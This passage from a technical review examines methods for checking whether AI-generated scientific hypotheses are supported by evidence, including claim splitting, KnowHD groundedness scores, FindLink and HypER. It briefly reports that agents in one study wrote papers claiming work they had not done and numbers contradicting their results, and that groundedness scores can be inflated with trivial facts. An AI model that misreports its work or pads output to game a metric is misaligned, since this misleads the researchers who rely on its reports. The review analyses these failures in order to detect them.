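| Hagar and colleagues | Support by supplied documents | Whole response | 30% |

The rates cannot be averaged because they use different units. Suppose ten responses contain 20 statements each, and three of the responses contain one unsupported statement each. The failure rate is then 30% per response but only 1.5% per statement. Rates also depend on what counts as failure. In *OpenBioRQ*, the rate rises from 16% to 63% if partial support counts as failure.

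In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents wrote 135 follow-up papers to existing scientific work, and 114 failed a check of research integrity. The most common reasons were that the paper did not match its code (90 papers), that its numbers contradicted the recorded results (85) and that it claimed work the agent had not done (68). A paper can have any of these serious faults without making a bad inference, so this widely reported result is even less relevant to how often connecting statements are wrong or unsupported. The nearest category to an unsupported step is "misleading comparisons or conclusions", and the nine agents' counts for it add up to 21 papers, or 16% of the 135. None of those 21 came from Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, though GPT-6 Astra was also the judge.

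All these studies also assess only what a system wrote, so they miss any connecting claims it left out. In the compound X example, the assistant wrote three accurate premises and one conclusion, and left out both bridging claims. An audit of its statements would rate 75% of them correct, even though the one that failed was the conclusion, the only statement the researcher asked for.

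## Checking each claim against a source passage

A reader can expose the gap in the argument about compound X by listing everything the argument needs, including the two bridging claims that the assistant left out, and looking for a passage that supports each item. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the hypothesis and its rationale into *atomic claims*, the smallest statements that a reader can check separately. Add any claims that the argument needs but leaves out.
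2. Keep each claim's qualifiers, such as the species, the dose and the word "may".
3. Find the passage most likely to settle each claim.
4. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, refutes it, or leaves it not established.

For compound X, the result is:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Compound X lowers protein P in cultured cells. | Supported |
| Patients who have more of protein P are sicker. | Supported |
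| Blocking protein P helps mice with the disease, under one experimental condition. | Supported |
| Compound X lowers protein P in patients. | Not established |
| Lowering protein P in patients helps them. | Not established |

The table omits the conclusion, which depends on the last two claims.

### Splitting the argument

Automatic checkers have used this approach since 2023, when Min and colleagues introduced FActScore. It breaks a biography written by a language model into short facts and checks each one against Wikipedia. Splitting the text helps because an unsupported part of a sentence can be easy to miss when the rest is well supported.

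Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, give an example from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with known verdicts. Two of its claims say that a gene variant increases two processes linked to Alzheimer's disease in lab-grown neurons. They differ in one word, with the variant either "delaying" or "causing" the degeneration of certain neurons. A checker that judged each sentence as a whole passed both. When each sentence was split into three smaller claims, the checker gave the two versions different verdicts. Across the SciFact claims tested, splitting raised accuracy from 54.1% to 79.9%. It made almost no difference on FEVER, a collection of mostly simple claims about Wikipedia topics.

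The paper describes the rule for combining the verdicts in two incompatible ways. Under one description, the majority decides, while under the other, a single refuted part refutes the whole sentence. A majority vote would pass both sentences about the neurons, since two of the three parts are supported in each. It would also pass the argument about compound X by three votes to two. But the steps of a hypothesis depend on one another, so one failed step breaks the argument.

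Splitting can also remove context a claim needs. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Splitting this into plain triples gives "France has a population of 64.5 million", which might be wrong if the population includes the overseas departments. TriQua keeps the year and the exclusion attached to the main statement as qualifiers, and its checker marks each part separately. If only the year is wrong, the sentence loses one point out of three.

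Scoring each part of a claim separately is sensible for a biography but can mislead for a hypothesis. Suppose an assistant writes "compound X lowers protein P in patients" and cites a study of cultured cells. "Compound X lowers protein P" could pass and only "in patients" would fail, for a score of one half. But the argument depends on the effect occurring in patients, so the whole claim should count as not established.

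Extracted facts lose conditions often enough to matter. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four people examine 451 facts that an earlier program had extracted from answers by two 2024 models. They judged 12.68% of the facts incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if people no longer wanted gold jewellery. The extracted fact included the fall in price but left out the condition.

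The program also missed an average of 1.24 facts in each answer about how events were related in time or by cause. These omissions are especially serious for a hypothesis, because a bridging step is often a causal link between two findings. If a splitter extracts both findings but drops the "because" between them, it omits the claim that most needs checking.

Splitting a claim into fixed parts can make checking less accurate. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) made small language models break each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence on each part. On FEVER, this reduced one model's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%. Across the tests where splitting lowered accuracy, the models recovered about half of the loss when they then compared the evidence with the full claim. A reader can also compare the evidence with the whole original sentence before accepting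 the verdicts on its parts.

Some tools would discard the hypothesis itself. *DecMetrics* (2025) includes a step that separates verifiable claims from other content, such as examples and hypotheticals, so that a model is not penalized for statements nobody could look up. This is reasonable for an encyclopedia article, but in a research proposal the hypothetical statements are the ones whose support is in question.

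A splitter can extract only the claims that a text contains, unless someone prompts it to identify what the argument assumes. The reader therefore has to supply the bridging claims, for example by asking what else must be true for each finding to be relevant to the conclusion. The first bridging claim is that compound X has the same effect in patients as in cultured cells, since otherwise the cell finding would not be relevant to treatment.

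### Finding the passage and giving a verdict

The passage needed to check a claim may be deep inside a paper. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that first reads the cited paper's abstract and stops if it supports or contradicts the claim. Otherwise, the checker tries to obtain the full text, picks the two sections closest in meaning to the claim, and judges the claim again.

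The abstract was enough to settle 67% of the claims in their test. The checker scored 86.7 out of 100, compared with 82.2 for the best method that read only abstracts. The test had 91 claims, so the difference is about four claims. Access is also a practical limit, since the program found 94.9% of the abstracts but 80.8% of the full texts for the 412 papers cited in the whole collection.

An abstract can state a broader conclusion than the results support, and a checker who reads only the abstract will miss the limits stated later in the paper. When much of the argument depends on a premise, the checker should read the methods and results even if the abstract seems to support that premise.

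Sadeghi and colleagues use three verdicts, which correspond to supported, refuted and not established. *RefVerifier* (2026) adds "partially supported" for claims that slightly overstate the evidence or shift its scope. That verdict is useful for a long sentence, but it doesn't show which part failed, and splitting the sentence further usually does. For example, "Compound X lowers protein P in cells and in patients" is partially supported if the source passage shows the effect only in cells. After splitting, the claim about cells is supported and the claim about patients is not established.

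The difference between a refuted claim and one that is not established matters more. If a trial finds that compound X leaves protein P unchanged in patients, the first bridging claim is refuted, at least for the dose and patients in that trial. If nobody has done such a trial, the claim is not established but may still be true. A checker that labels both cases "unsupported" doesn't show whether the hypothesis has failed a test or has never been tested.

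### The cited paper or the whole literature

A checker can compare a claim with the paper cited for it or search the whole literature for evidence, and the two checks can disagree. In *OpenBioRQ*, a model stated that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic disease. The figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial, but the identifier it gave belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. This claim fails a check against the cited paper, but would probably pass a literature search, which would leave the wrong citation in place.

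Checking that the cited paper exists would not have helped either. Of the 4,863 citations in that audit, only 0.7% did not lead to a real paper.

Checking a claim only against the paper it cites misses contrary evidence published elsewhere. For example, if someone in 1990 had cited the first report of the fish-oil trial, this check would have missed the full report that narrowed its result.

A literature search can miss evidence, so "not established" means only that the search found no support with the terms and collection of papers it used. The checker can make the opposite error by accepting a paper about different patients or a different dose as support.

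It makes sense to check a premise first against the paper the assistant cites as evidence, and then to search for contrary results. A bridging claim usually has no citation, so checking it requires a search for support.

Two older measures, *citation recall* and *citation precision*, summarise checks against cited papers. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for answers with citations, made them standard for language models. Recall is the share of statements that their cited passages together fully support. Precision is the share of citations that contribute to such support. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a source may cover only part of a long sentence, or add nothing beyond what another citation provides. The first problem lowers recall and the second lowers precision.

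Suppose the assistant gives one correct citation for each of its three findings but none for its conclusion. All three citations support their findings, so precision is 3/3, or 100%. Recall is 3/4, or 75%, because the conclusion has no citation. Neither measure counts the two bridging claims that the assistant left out.

Recall was low in early systems. According to Al Kalbani and colleagues, Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were not supported by the sources it cited.

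### KnowHD and the groundedness score

The procedure has a direct application to hypotheses in KnowHD, a checker that Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, built for biomedicine. A language model first turns a hypothesis and its rationale into a list of claims. For each claim, KnowHD retrieves up to eight passages from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, by matching words. It can also retrieve known relations from a knowledge graph if they connect two things that the claim mentions. A language model then reads this material and answers 1 if it supports the claim and 0 if it does not. The groundedness score is the average of these answers:

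groundedness(h) = supported claims / all claims

Here h is the hypothesis and its rationale. In the paper's formula, a claim counts only if the retrieved material entails it. But the model is instructed to judge only whether the material "supports" the claim, with no definition of support, so it may apply a looser standard. The answer 0 also doesn't distinguish refuted claims from unestablished ones.

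Xiong and colleagues built a benchmark called TruthHypo to test whether well-grounded hypotheses are more often true. They split a graph of relations, which a program had extracted from biomedical papers, by date. The evidence came from papers published before 2023, and the hypotheses to be tested came from relations first reported in 2024 or later. They removed any pair of entities that the earlier graph already connected and kept only relations that more than one later paper reported.

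Each of the 2,024 questions names two things, such as a chemical and a gene, and asks how they are related. The possible answers are two opposite effects, such as a positive and a negative correlation, or no relation. For a third of the questions, the expected answer is "no relation" because the knowledge base lists no direct relation between the pair. One could still exist, so an answer that the benchmark marks wrong could turn out to be right.

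The models were two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, all from 2024. Their scores are out of date, but the relation between groundedness and truth is still informative. The results below are for the smaller GPT-4o model.

On questions about chemicals and genes, KnowHD could verify up to 76.30% of the model's claims from the literature when the model had read retrieved papers before answering. When the model had read only relations from the graph, the share was 51.08%, but it rose to 73.03% for the same answers once KnowHD could also use the graph. A low score can therefore mean that the checker lacks the evidence the model used. When the model had read nothing, KnowHD still found support in the literature for 67.34% of its claims, so the score doesn't show whether an answer came from the retrieved papers.

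Better-grounded answers were more often correct. The model answered 60.96% of the chemical–gene questions correctly when given both papers and graph relations. Among answers with a groundedness score above 80%, accuracy was 72.77%. This difference is useful, but more than a quarter of the well-grounded answers were still wrong. Part of the difference may also be due to topic, because a much-studied gene has more passages that can support a rationale and may be easier to reason about.

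Xiong and colleagues also had the model write five answers to each question and chose the one with the highest groundedness score. With both kinds of evidence available, accuracy averaged 63.44% over the three types of question, compared with 59.93% in the main test, where the model answered once. Without external knowledge, choosing by groundedness was less accurate than taking a majority vote among the five answers (59.83% against 61.86%).

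They then tried open-ended hypotheses, without fixed answers to choose from. They selected 54 pairs in which one hypothesis had a much higher grounding score than the other, on average 84% against 41%. Two experts chose the hypothesis in each pair that they thought more likely to be true. The experts agreed on 80% of the pairs and preferred the better-grounded hypothesis in 59.26% of cases.

This is weak evidence. Counting each pair once gives 32 pairs against 22, and a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five if groundedness made no difference. The paper reports a p-value of 0.027. Treating 59% and 41% as results from two separate samples gives this value, but the percentages are not independent, because each choice for one hypothesis is a choice against the other.

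### What the score leaves out

TruthHypo's scores also can't measure whether the bridging step from the rationale to the new relation is sound. The relations to be predicted were absent from the earlier graph by design, and KnowHD's literature ended before 2023. If the list of claims includes the new relation, a strict checker should normally mark it unsupported, even when it is true. The score therefore measures how well the rationale is supported.

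Checking each claim against a source passage can even favour answers that contain no inferential step. Xiong and colleagues found two typical kinds of error among highly grounded hypotheses. In one, the model concluded that there was no relation despite evidence for one. In the other, it repeated or paraphrased the material it had been given, without any real reasoning. A paraphrase gets an excellent groundedness score because it adds nothing to its sources.

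General quality ratings have a different bias. In *HypoKG*, Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar (2026) asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to explain how an enzyme might be linked to a rare disease. Some prompts gave the whole chain of known biochemical relations between the two, and others named only the enzyme and the disease. Model judges scored the explanations out of 25, based on five criteria.

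Hypotheses written without the chain had a higher average total rating (16.68) than those from the better of the two prompts that supplied it (15.14). The chain most improved ratings of whether the claim was in proportion to the evidence. Putting the intermediate steps in the wrong order lowered this rating by 0.79 points on a scale of 1 to 5. Choosing hypotheses by total rating would therefore tend to favor those with less evidence behind them.

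### How extra facts raise the score

The groundedness score depends on which claims are on the list. For compound X, the three findings are supported and the two bridging claims are not, so the score is 3/5, or 0.60. If the assistant adds five easily verified textbook facts to its rationale, such as what kind of molecule protein P is and which organs the disease affects, the score rises to 8/10, or 0.80, even though these facts add no new evidence about whether compound X works in patients.

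| Claims on the list | Score |
|---|---|
| Three findings | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Three findings and the assistant's conclusion | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Three findings and two bridging claims | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| The same five claims and five textbook facts | 8/10 = 0.80 |

Adding t textbook facts to the five claims makes the score (3 + t)/(5 + t), which approaches 1 as t grows, even though the same two claims remain unsupported. Six textbook facts would raise the score above 80%, the level at which answers in TruthHypo were more accurate.

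In the first row, leaving claims out raises the supported share even more than adding facts does. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* makes the same point about models that drop difficult statements. Their supported share rises, but the text conveys less.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, showed that such scores are easy to inflate. A biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times can get a perfect score. They also found that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive statements could exceed 80% without conveying substantial knowledge.

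Their remedy, Core, filters the list before checking to remove repetition and trivia. It never keeps two claims when one follows from the other, and it gives more weight to claims that are surprising given what is obvious about the subject. The five textbook facts about protein P might well pass this filter, since they are distinct and would not be obvious to a general reader.

A simpler protection is to report premises and bridging claims separately, so that textbook facts can increase only the count of supported premises. For compound X, 3 of 3 premises and 0 of 2 bridging claims are supported.

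### Letting the checker abstain

KnowHD assigns every claim a 1 or a 0. A newer method, presented in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, November 2026), can also leave a claim undecided. It collects possible supporting passages and possible refuting passages separately, and uses claims with known evidence to set the cutoff for each collection.

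The method works as follows for supporting passages:

1. A scoring model estimates, for a claim and a passage, the probability that the passage supports the claim.
2. For each of n practice claims, people have already marked which passages support it. The method records the highest probability that the scoring model gave to any of these.
3. It sorts the n recorded values from highest to lowest and takes the value at position k as the cutoff, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the rate of misses that the user will accept.
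4. For a new claim, it returns every passage that scores at or above the cutoff.

With 1,000 practice claims and α = 0.10, k is 900.9 rounded up, or 901. About 90% of the practice claims have a true supporting passage that reaches the cutoff. If the new claims and the practice claims could have been drawn from the same pool in any order, the method has at least a 90% chance of including at least one true supporting passage for a new claim. The calculation for refuting passages is the same.

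If only one of the two collections contains passages, the verdict follows that collection. If both do, the verdict follows the one with the higher-scoring passage. The method abstains if both are empty or they tie.

One test claim was that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. Two versions of the same Wikipedia paragraph gave 40,625 and 40,627 cases. The method classified the first as supporting the claim and the second as refuting it, so a reader would see a conflict that a checker looking only for support would miss.

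The guarantee covers only the passages, not the verdict or the decision to abstain. It also requires the search to have found a true supporting passage. A premise can meet that condition, but a bridging claim that nobody has established cannot, and a reliable refusal to decide would be most useful for such claims.

The method aimed to include a true supporting passage for 90% of eligible claims, and it did so for 92.1% in its main test. It returned an average of 3.26 passages per claim as supporting, but fewer than half of them supported the claim, so a person still had to read them. On FEVER, it fell short of the target, with 83.3% for support and 81.5% for refutation.

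FEVER also includes claims without sufficient evidence, which makes it a better test of abstention. When the method abstained, it was right to do so 73.3% of the time, and it abstained on 72.8% of the claims where it should have. Overall, 80.2% of its decisions were correct, about the same as for a much simpler method that looked only at the highest-scoring passage (80.5%).

Jenkins and Cardei also ran a small trial with a working search engine and a language model that wrote the answers. Of the 194 claims in those answers, 142 had neither supporting nor refuting evidence among the retrieved passages, and the method did not abstain on any of them. The trial was unusual, because most of the claims were about missing information rather than the subject of the question, and the cutoffs came from a different kind of data. Even so, a checker that can abstain may not do so when the evidence is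 missing.

The method also scores each passage separately, so it can overlook a claim that only several findings together support.

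## Checking whether the findings together support the hypothesis

Checking each claim only against its own passage can show that every premise is sound, but not that the premises fit together, because that requires comparing them with each other.

### How accurate findings fail to connect

Swanson's argument led from fish oil to changes in the blood, and from those changes to Raynaud's. *Enriched knowledge representation in biological fields* lists the changes as lower viscosity (thinner blood), less clumping of platelets, and less reactive blood vessels. If one finding links fish oil to one of these changes and another finding links a different change to Raynaud's, the two findings together do not connect fish oil to Raynaud's.

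Research published before Swanson's article shows how easily someone could miss this. In *Platelet-membrane fatty acids, platelet aggregation, and thromboxane formation during a mackerel diet* (1980), seven healthy men ate a mackerel diet for a week, and their platelets then clumped less. In *Beneficial effect of fish oil on blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease* (1984), patients with narrowed arteries took fish oil containing 1.8 grams a day of EPA, an omega-3 fatty acid, and had thinner blood after seven weeks. According to *EpiphaNet*, a few reports had described thicker blood and less flexible red blood cells in patients with Raynaud's.

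The mackerel study and the reports of thick blood are both accurate, but their findings do not connect, because the study is about platelets and the reports are about viscosity. The 1984 trial is also about viscosity, but its patients had a different disease, so the argument still needs the claim that fish oil thins the blood of people with Raynaud's. The dose also has to match. The patients in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* took 3.96 grams of EPA a day, more than twice the 1.8 grams used in the 1984 trial, so the benefit in primary Raynaud's does not show that the lower dose would help.

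An argument can fail even when all its findings match, because a treatment may act in more than one way. *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice* gives the example of the old advice to lay infants on their front. This was meant to keep them from choking on vomit, but the position had other dangers, such as a pillow blocking their breathing, and infants died. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) requires that each link in a path through a knowledge graph have support and that the whole path yield a coherent mechanism or prediction.

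Programs can compare the contexts of two findings, but only roughly. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2012), in *Discovering context-specific relationships from biological literature by using multi-level context terms*, looked for drugs that might affect Alzheimer's disease through a particular gene. For each drug–gene link and each gene–disease link, their program listed the other medical terms in the same abstracts, and it favoured pairs of links with similar lists. More of its top-ranked proposals appeared in databases of known drug–disease relations than when it ignored context, but the share was only about 19% even with the larger database. Some of the rest may be true but missing from the databases. Similar terms are weak evidence that two findings were made under matching conditions, since a mouse study and a trial in patients can mention the same genes and drugs.

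Even people who work on study context can easily lose it. Lee and colleagues write that the 1989 trial clinically proved Swanson's hypothesis, but they don't mention that the benefit did not extend to patients with secondary Raynaud's.

### Writing out the premises

A reader can make mismatches visible by writing the argument out in a fixed form. The fields below follow those that Wei and colleagues have their model fill in:

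1. Write each premise as a single statement, with its study context in a separate column.
2. Record its direction, meaning what goes up or down, or that nothing changed.
3. Record its origin, which can be an observation, an author's claim, or a candidate, meaning an idea that the assistant or the question introduced.
4. Record its status as supported, refuted or not established.
5. State the relation that the hypothesis proposes, in the same form.
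6. List the conditions that must match for the premises to support that relation.
7. Mark each condition for which there is no evidence.

The first five steps give this table for compound X:

| | Statement | Study context | Direction | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Compound X lowers protein P | Cultured cells | P down | Observation | Supported |
| Premise 2 | Those with more protein P are sicker | Patients, without treatment | P up, illness up | Observation | Supported |
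| Premise 3 | Blocking protein P helps | Mice, one experimental condition | P blocked, illness down | Observation | Supported |
| Bridging claim 1 | Compound X lowers protein P | Patients | P down | Candidate | Not established |
| Bridging claim 2 | Lowering protein P helps | Patients | P down, illness down | Candidate | Not established |
| Proposed relation | Compound X treats the disease | Patients | Illness down | Candidate | Not established |

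Premise 1 and bridging claim 1 now have the same statement and differ only in study context. This difference was easy to overlook in the assistant's prose.

The direction column helps identify a different mistake, an argument that conflicts with itself even though each citation is correct. For example, if sicker patients had *less* of protein P, premise 2 would suggest that lowering it could do harm. Direction is separate from status because a negative statement, such as "compound X does not lower protein P in patients", can be supported.

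The last two steps concern the conditions. For compound X they include at least these:

- Dose: patients can tolerate enough of compound X to produce the concentration used in the dish.
- Place: compound X lowers protein P in the tissue where the disease occurs.
- Kind of change: lowering the amount of protein P has the same effect as blocking it. Premise 1 is about the amount, whereas the mice in premise 3 may have had as much of the protein as before, in a form that could not act.
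- Size: compound X lowers protein P by enough to make a difference.
- Setting: patients resemble the mice in whatever experimental condition the benefit depended on.

None of the three findings shows whether any of these conditions holds, so the reader marks all five as missing. Wei and colleagues instruct their model to write conditions that are specific and testable and that don't assume the conclusion. "More research is needed" is not specific, and "compound X works in patients" assumes the conclusion. "A tolerable dose of compound X halves protein P in the diseased tissue" meets the requirements, because a study could test it.

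Step 5 guards against checking the wrong hypothesis. In one case that Wei and colleagues describe, the evidence was about whether drug A combined with therapy B improves survival, but the model's plan for testing this was about drug C and resistance to therapy B. In such a case, every source could be accurate and still be irrelevant to the test.

The table also needs a place for evidence against the hypothesis. *ScholarStack* (2026) describes a system that stores findings for research agents to reuse and marks each finding cited in a synthesis as supporting, opposing or limiting. The system records a disagreement only when findings conflict under comparable conditions. For example, if blocking protein P failed to help mice under a second experimental condition, that result would limit premise 3 without contradicting it.

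Medicine has used a similar procedure for much longer. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Procedure Manual Section 6. Methods for Arriving at a Recommendation* explains how the panel assesses preventive care, such as screening, when direct evidence that it improves health is lacking. The panel examines each link separately, including the accuracy of the test, the benefits and harms of early treatment, and whether changes in an intermediate measure go with changes in health. Bridging claim 2 is a link of this last kind, with protein P as the intermediate measure. Few other rating systems assess whether the causal pathway as a whole is coherent. *Rating the quality of a body of evidence*, a review of systems for grading evidence on health and social interventions, found only three that do.

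Researchers sometimes publish tables of this sort. *Atrial fibroblast metabolic reprogramming in atrial fibrillation*, a review about a common heart rhythm disorder, has separate columns for clinical evidence, evidence about mechanisms and how direct it is, and the "defensible inference and remaining gap". One row covers SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs for diabetes and heart failure. In human heart cells grown in a dish, one of these drugs reduced changes linked to scarring. In pooled trials, patients taking the drugs had the rhythm disorder roughly 10% to 14% less often, although most of these trials recorded it only as an adverse event.

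Together these findings do not fully connect the cell results to the patient results. The table shows that the trials studied different patients and different outcomes, and that the cell experiments did not measure metabolism, the mechanism the review is about. A randomised trial of 200 patients who had undergone a procedure to correct their heart rhythm also found no reduction in early recurrence. But that trial excluded people with diabetes, heart failure or chronic kidney disease, and its margin of error was wide, so it doesn't refute the pooled result.

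### Training a model to judge the connection

Filling in such a table takes expertise and time, so Wei and colleagues tried to train a model to do it. Their system, FindLink, comes with GI-TraceBench, a benchmark of 10,282 questions about cancers of the digestive system. A little over half of the questions ask which passage supports a statement. About a fifth are discovery questions, which present findings and ask what relation they suggest and under which conditions, what evidence is missing, and which conclusions the findings don't support. The rest ask how well the evidence supports a hypothesis, how to test it, and what result would count against it. Every question comes with its evidence, so the benchmark tests how well a system interprets findings, not whether it can find them.

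FindLink uses Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and works in two stages:

- Premise grounding: the model turns the evidence into at most 32 premises and records the context, direction, origin, sources and status of each.
- Structured reasoning: the model writes a plan that shows which premises lead to which relation, which conditions remain unmet, and whether it considers each inference valid.

A *compiler*, here an ordinary program with fixed rules, then checks the plan before the model writes its answer. It checks that no statement in the plan ends up supporting itself, that every premise and passage the plan refers to exists, and that the links to sources are consistent. If a step has an unmet condition, the compiler also attaches that condition to the conclusions that depend on the step.

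The compiler does not check whether the premises entail the relation or even make it more likely, so the model alone judges the bridging step. For compound X, the model could join the three premises directly to "compound X treats the disease", label the inference valid, and list one trivial condition. The compiler would presumably accept this plan as long as the references were in order.

Wei and colleagues tested FindLink on 1,545 questions from topics that were not in the training set. They compared it with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training on questions and answers without the two stages. They also trained a version that wrote premises but skipped the reasoning stage. Several of the scores use F1, a measure that is high only when precision and recall are both high:

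F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision here is the share of the model's items that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that the model gave. On a scale of 0 to 100, the results were:

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Without the reasoning stage | FindLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 67.95 | 83.57 | 87.25 |
| Discovery questions | 60.80 | 79.22 | 87.94 |
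| – Identifying the premises | 59.93 | 88.10 | 87.69 |
| – Naming the relation | 58.69 | 76.44 | 88.98 |
| – Keeping to the study context | 61.63 | 89.74 | 92.36 |
| – Judging whether the evidence suffices | 62.06 | 60.71 | 78.40 |

The version without the reasoning stage identified the right premises as well as the full system did, but it was much worse at naming the relation and at judging whether the evidence was sufficient. On sufficiency, it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that a system can get much better at finding the right premises without getting better at judging what they jointly support.

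Sufficiency, which measures whether the model correctly decides to answer, answer cautiously, or abstain, was also the full system's weakest component. The discovery score is the average of the four components in the table and a fifth, coverage of the missing evidence, so FindLink's coverage score must be about 92. The system seems better at listing what evidence is missing than at deciding whether the remaining evidence is enough for a conclusion.

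The reasoning stage did not improve every score. The version without it scored slightly higher (91.93 against 89.79) on the questions about evaluating hypotheses, which most resemble what a reader of an assistant's proposal has to do.

FindLink's score of 87.25 is limited evidence of how well it judges scientific connections in general. The benchmark covers a single field, and a program derived some of the reference answers from structured records of the papers. Two reviewers with computing backgrounds checked a fifth of the questions and confirmed every label. They could compare a label with its passage, but an oncologist could better judge whether a missing condition invalidates a treatment hypothesis.

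The scoring also favours systems trained on the benchmark's format. To score a relation, for example, it compares identifiers and relation types with those in the reference answer, so a correct answer that is worded differently may score low. Four commercial models without this training scored 26 to 29 overall, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 26.39. On a sample of 24 questions, however, three human raters gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an average of 4.25 out of 5 and FindLink 4.40, and a model judge ranked the systems much as the raters did. Most of the 61-point gap between FindLink and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the benchmark therefore probably reflects the format. The comparison also left out the strongest commercial models available in late 2026.

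Comparing versions of the same small model is fairer because they had all learned the format. But FindLink had two more rounds of training than the ordinary fine-tuned version, with more detailed examples, which may explain some of its 19-point lead.

### Chains of papers that follow from one another

Another approach is to judge the chain of papers behind a hypothesis. Vasu and colleagues built such chains to train their system, HypER. They started from a medical paper and retrieved papers that cited it within two years. A large model labelled each citing paper 0 if it was irrelevant, 1 if its hypothesis was *inspired by* the earlier paper, and 2 if its hypothesis was at least partly *dependent on* the earlier paper's findings. These labels agreed only moderately with experts' labels. The program then picked one of the best papers and repeated the search from there. The resulting 379 chains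 had nine papers on average.

There were two kinds of invalid chains of papers. In the easy kind, 10% to 50% of the papers in the middle were replaced with irrelevant papers from the same year. In the hard kind, the chain was broken at some point and continued with papers that followed from one another but not from the beginning. The hard kind is closer to the errors a reader of a hypothesis has to detect, because each part makes sense on its own and only the step between them is invalid.

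They trained Phi-3-mini, another small model, to tell valid chains from invalid ones and to name the papers where an invalid chain breaks. Training raised its F1 for telling them apart by an average of 22 points across two versions of the task. When the model saw only the chain, F1 rose from 77 to 85. When it also saw the hypothesis the chain was supposed to lead to, F1 rose from 50, little better than guessing, to 86.

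Finding the invalid link in a chain of papers was much harder. F1 on that task reached only 30 after training, up from between 11 and 14. A reader who knows only that a chain of nine papers is invalid still has to check every link.

Neighbouring papers in a chain are about equally similar whether or not the chain is valid. A program that compares texts by meaning gave them an average similarity of 0.988 in valid chains and 0.987 in invalid ones. An assistant that selects papers for their similarity could therefore assemble an invalid chain as easily as a valid one.

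HypER's training did little to improve the hypotheses. Vasu and colleagues used a program to rate how well the model's explanations agreed with the papers in the chain, which is a different measure from KnowHD's share of supported claims. On valid chains, HypER averaged 0.327 and the untrained model 0.305. With about 30 explanations from each model and a typical spread of 0.12 to 0.14 between explanations, this difference could easily be due to chance. HypER also scored higher on the easy invalid chains (0.364) than on the valid ones, so a high rating does not indicate that the chain behind a hypothesis is sound.

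Even a perfect score at telling valid chains from invalid ones would leave the bridging step unchecked, because "inspired by" and "dependent on" are both weaker than "supports". Suppose the cell study led to a trial of compound X in patients, and the trial found no benefit. The trial's hypothesis would depend on the cell study's finding, so the link would deserve a 2, even though the trial's result counts against the treatment.

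One of the published valid chains begins with a self-management programme for people with chronic diseases, continues through trials of community health workers in diabetes care, and ends with a training course for home carers in South Africa. HypER proposed from this chain that teams of nurses and community health workers bring lasting improvements in blood sugar and fewer emergency visits. Each paper has a plausible connection with the one before, but the last evaluated carers' knowledge and skills, so it cannot support a claim about patients' blood sugar.

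The labels also exclude some of the best evidence. The large model had instructions to give 0 to every review, including systematic reviews, because reviews do not propose new hypotheses. That rule makes sense for tracing how ideas develop, but a good systematic review is often the first thing to look for when checking whether a link holds.

### Recording objections

FindLink's compiler and HypER's chains both lack a way to force a particular question about an inference. He and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Natural Language*, propose one with Lara, a formal language for scientific arguments. Authors write down their claims, the evidence, the inferences between them, and any known objections. Each type of inference comes with mandatory *critical questions*, and an argument that leaves one of them unanswered can't support its claim. A program then applies fixed rules. It first accepts arguments that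 face no objection, rejects the arguments these defeat, and repeats until nothing changes. Each claim ends up with one of four statuses:

- Justified: at least one complete argument for the claim survives all objections.
- Defeated: there are complete arguments for it, but objections defeat all of them.
- Contested: no argument for it wins, but at least one remains undecided.
- Gap: there is no complete argument for it.

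The claim in the running example is that a new method improves accuracy on a certain kind of data. The critical questions are whether the experiment was randomised, whether the sample was large enough, and whether the effect holds on other data. In the first version, the authors cannot answer the last question, so the claim is a gap. In the second, they answer it but also declare an objection, that the effect vanished when the data changed, so the claim is defeated. A defeated claim may still be true, because the objection shows only that this inference does not establish it.

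For compound X, a rule for applying findings in cells to patients could require knowing whether patients can tolerate an effective dose. Until this is known, the treatment claim would be marked as a gap. This is more informative than a low score because it identifies the unanswered question.

He and Liu tested the checks by running the program on 655 inputs with one or more checks switched off. Without the check on critical questions, the program accepted 18 incomplete arguments that it would otherwise have rejected. He and Liu had planted such defects, so the result shows that the check works but not how often researchers leave these questions unanswered.

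Much like FindLink's compiler, Lara does not check whether the evidence is accurate or whether the formal claim means the same as the sentence it stands for. Someone also has to choose the critical questions. If the rule for cells and patients included no question about dose, Lara could label an argument that ignored dose as justified.

### How uncertainty accumulates

A chain of inferences is less certain than its links. Suppose the case for compound X needs three things to be true in patients: the compound reaches the diseased tissue, it lowers protein P there, and lowering protein P slows the disease. If each has a probability of 0.8 and they are independent, the probability that all three are true is

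0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

So three links that each look fairly safe make an argument little better than a coin toss. Five such links would give 0.33.

Links are seldom independent, though. The general rule is

P(all three) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

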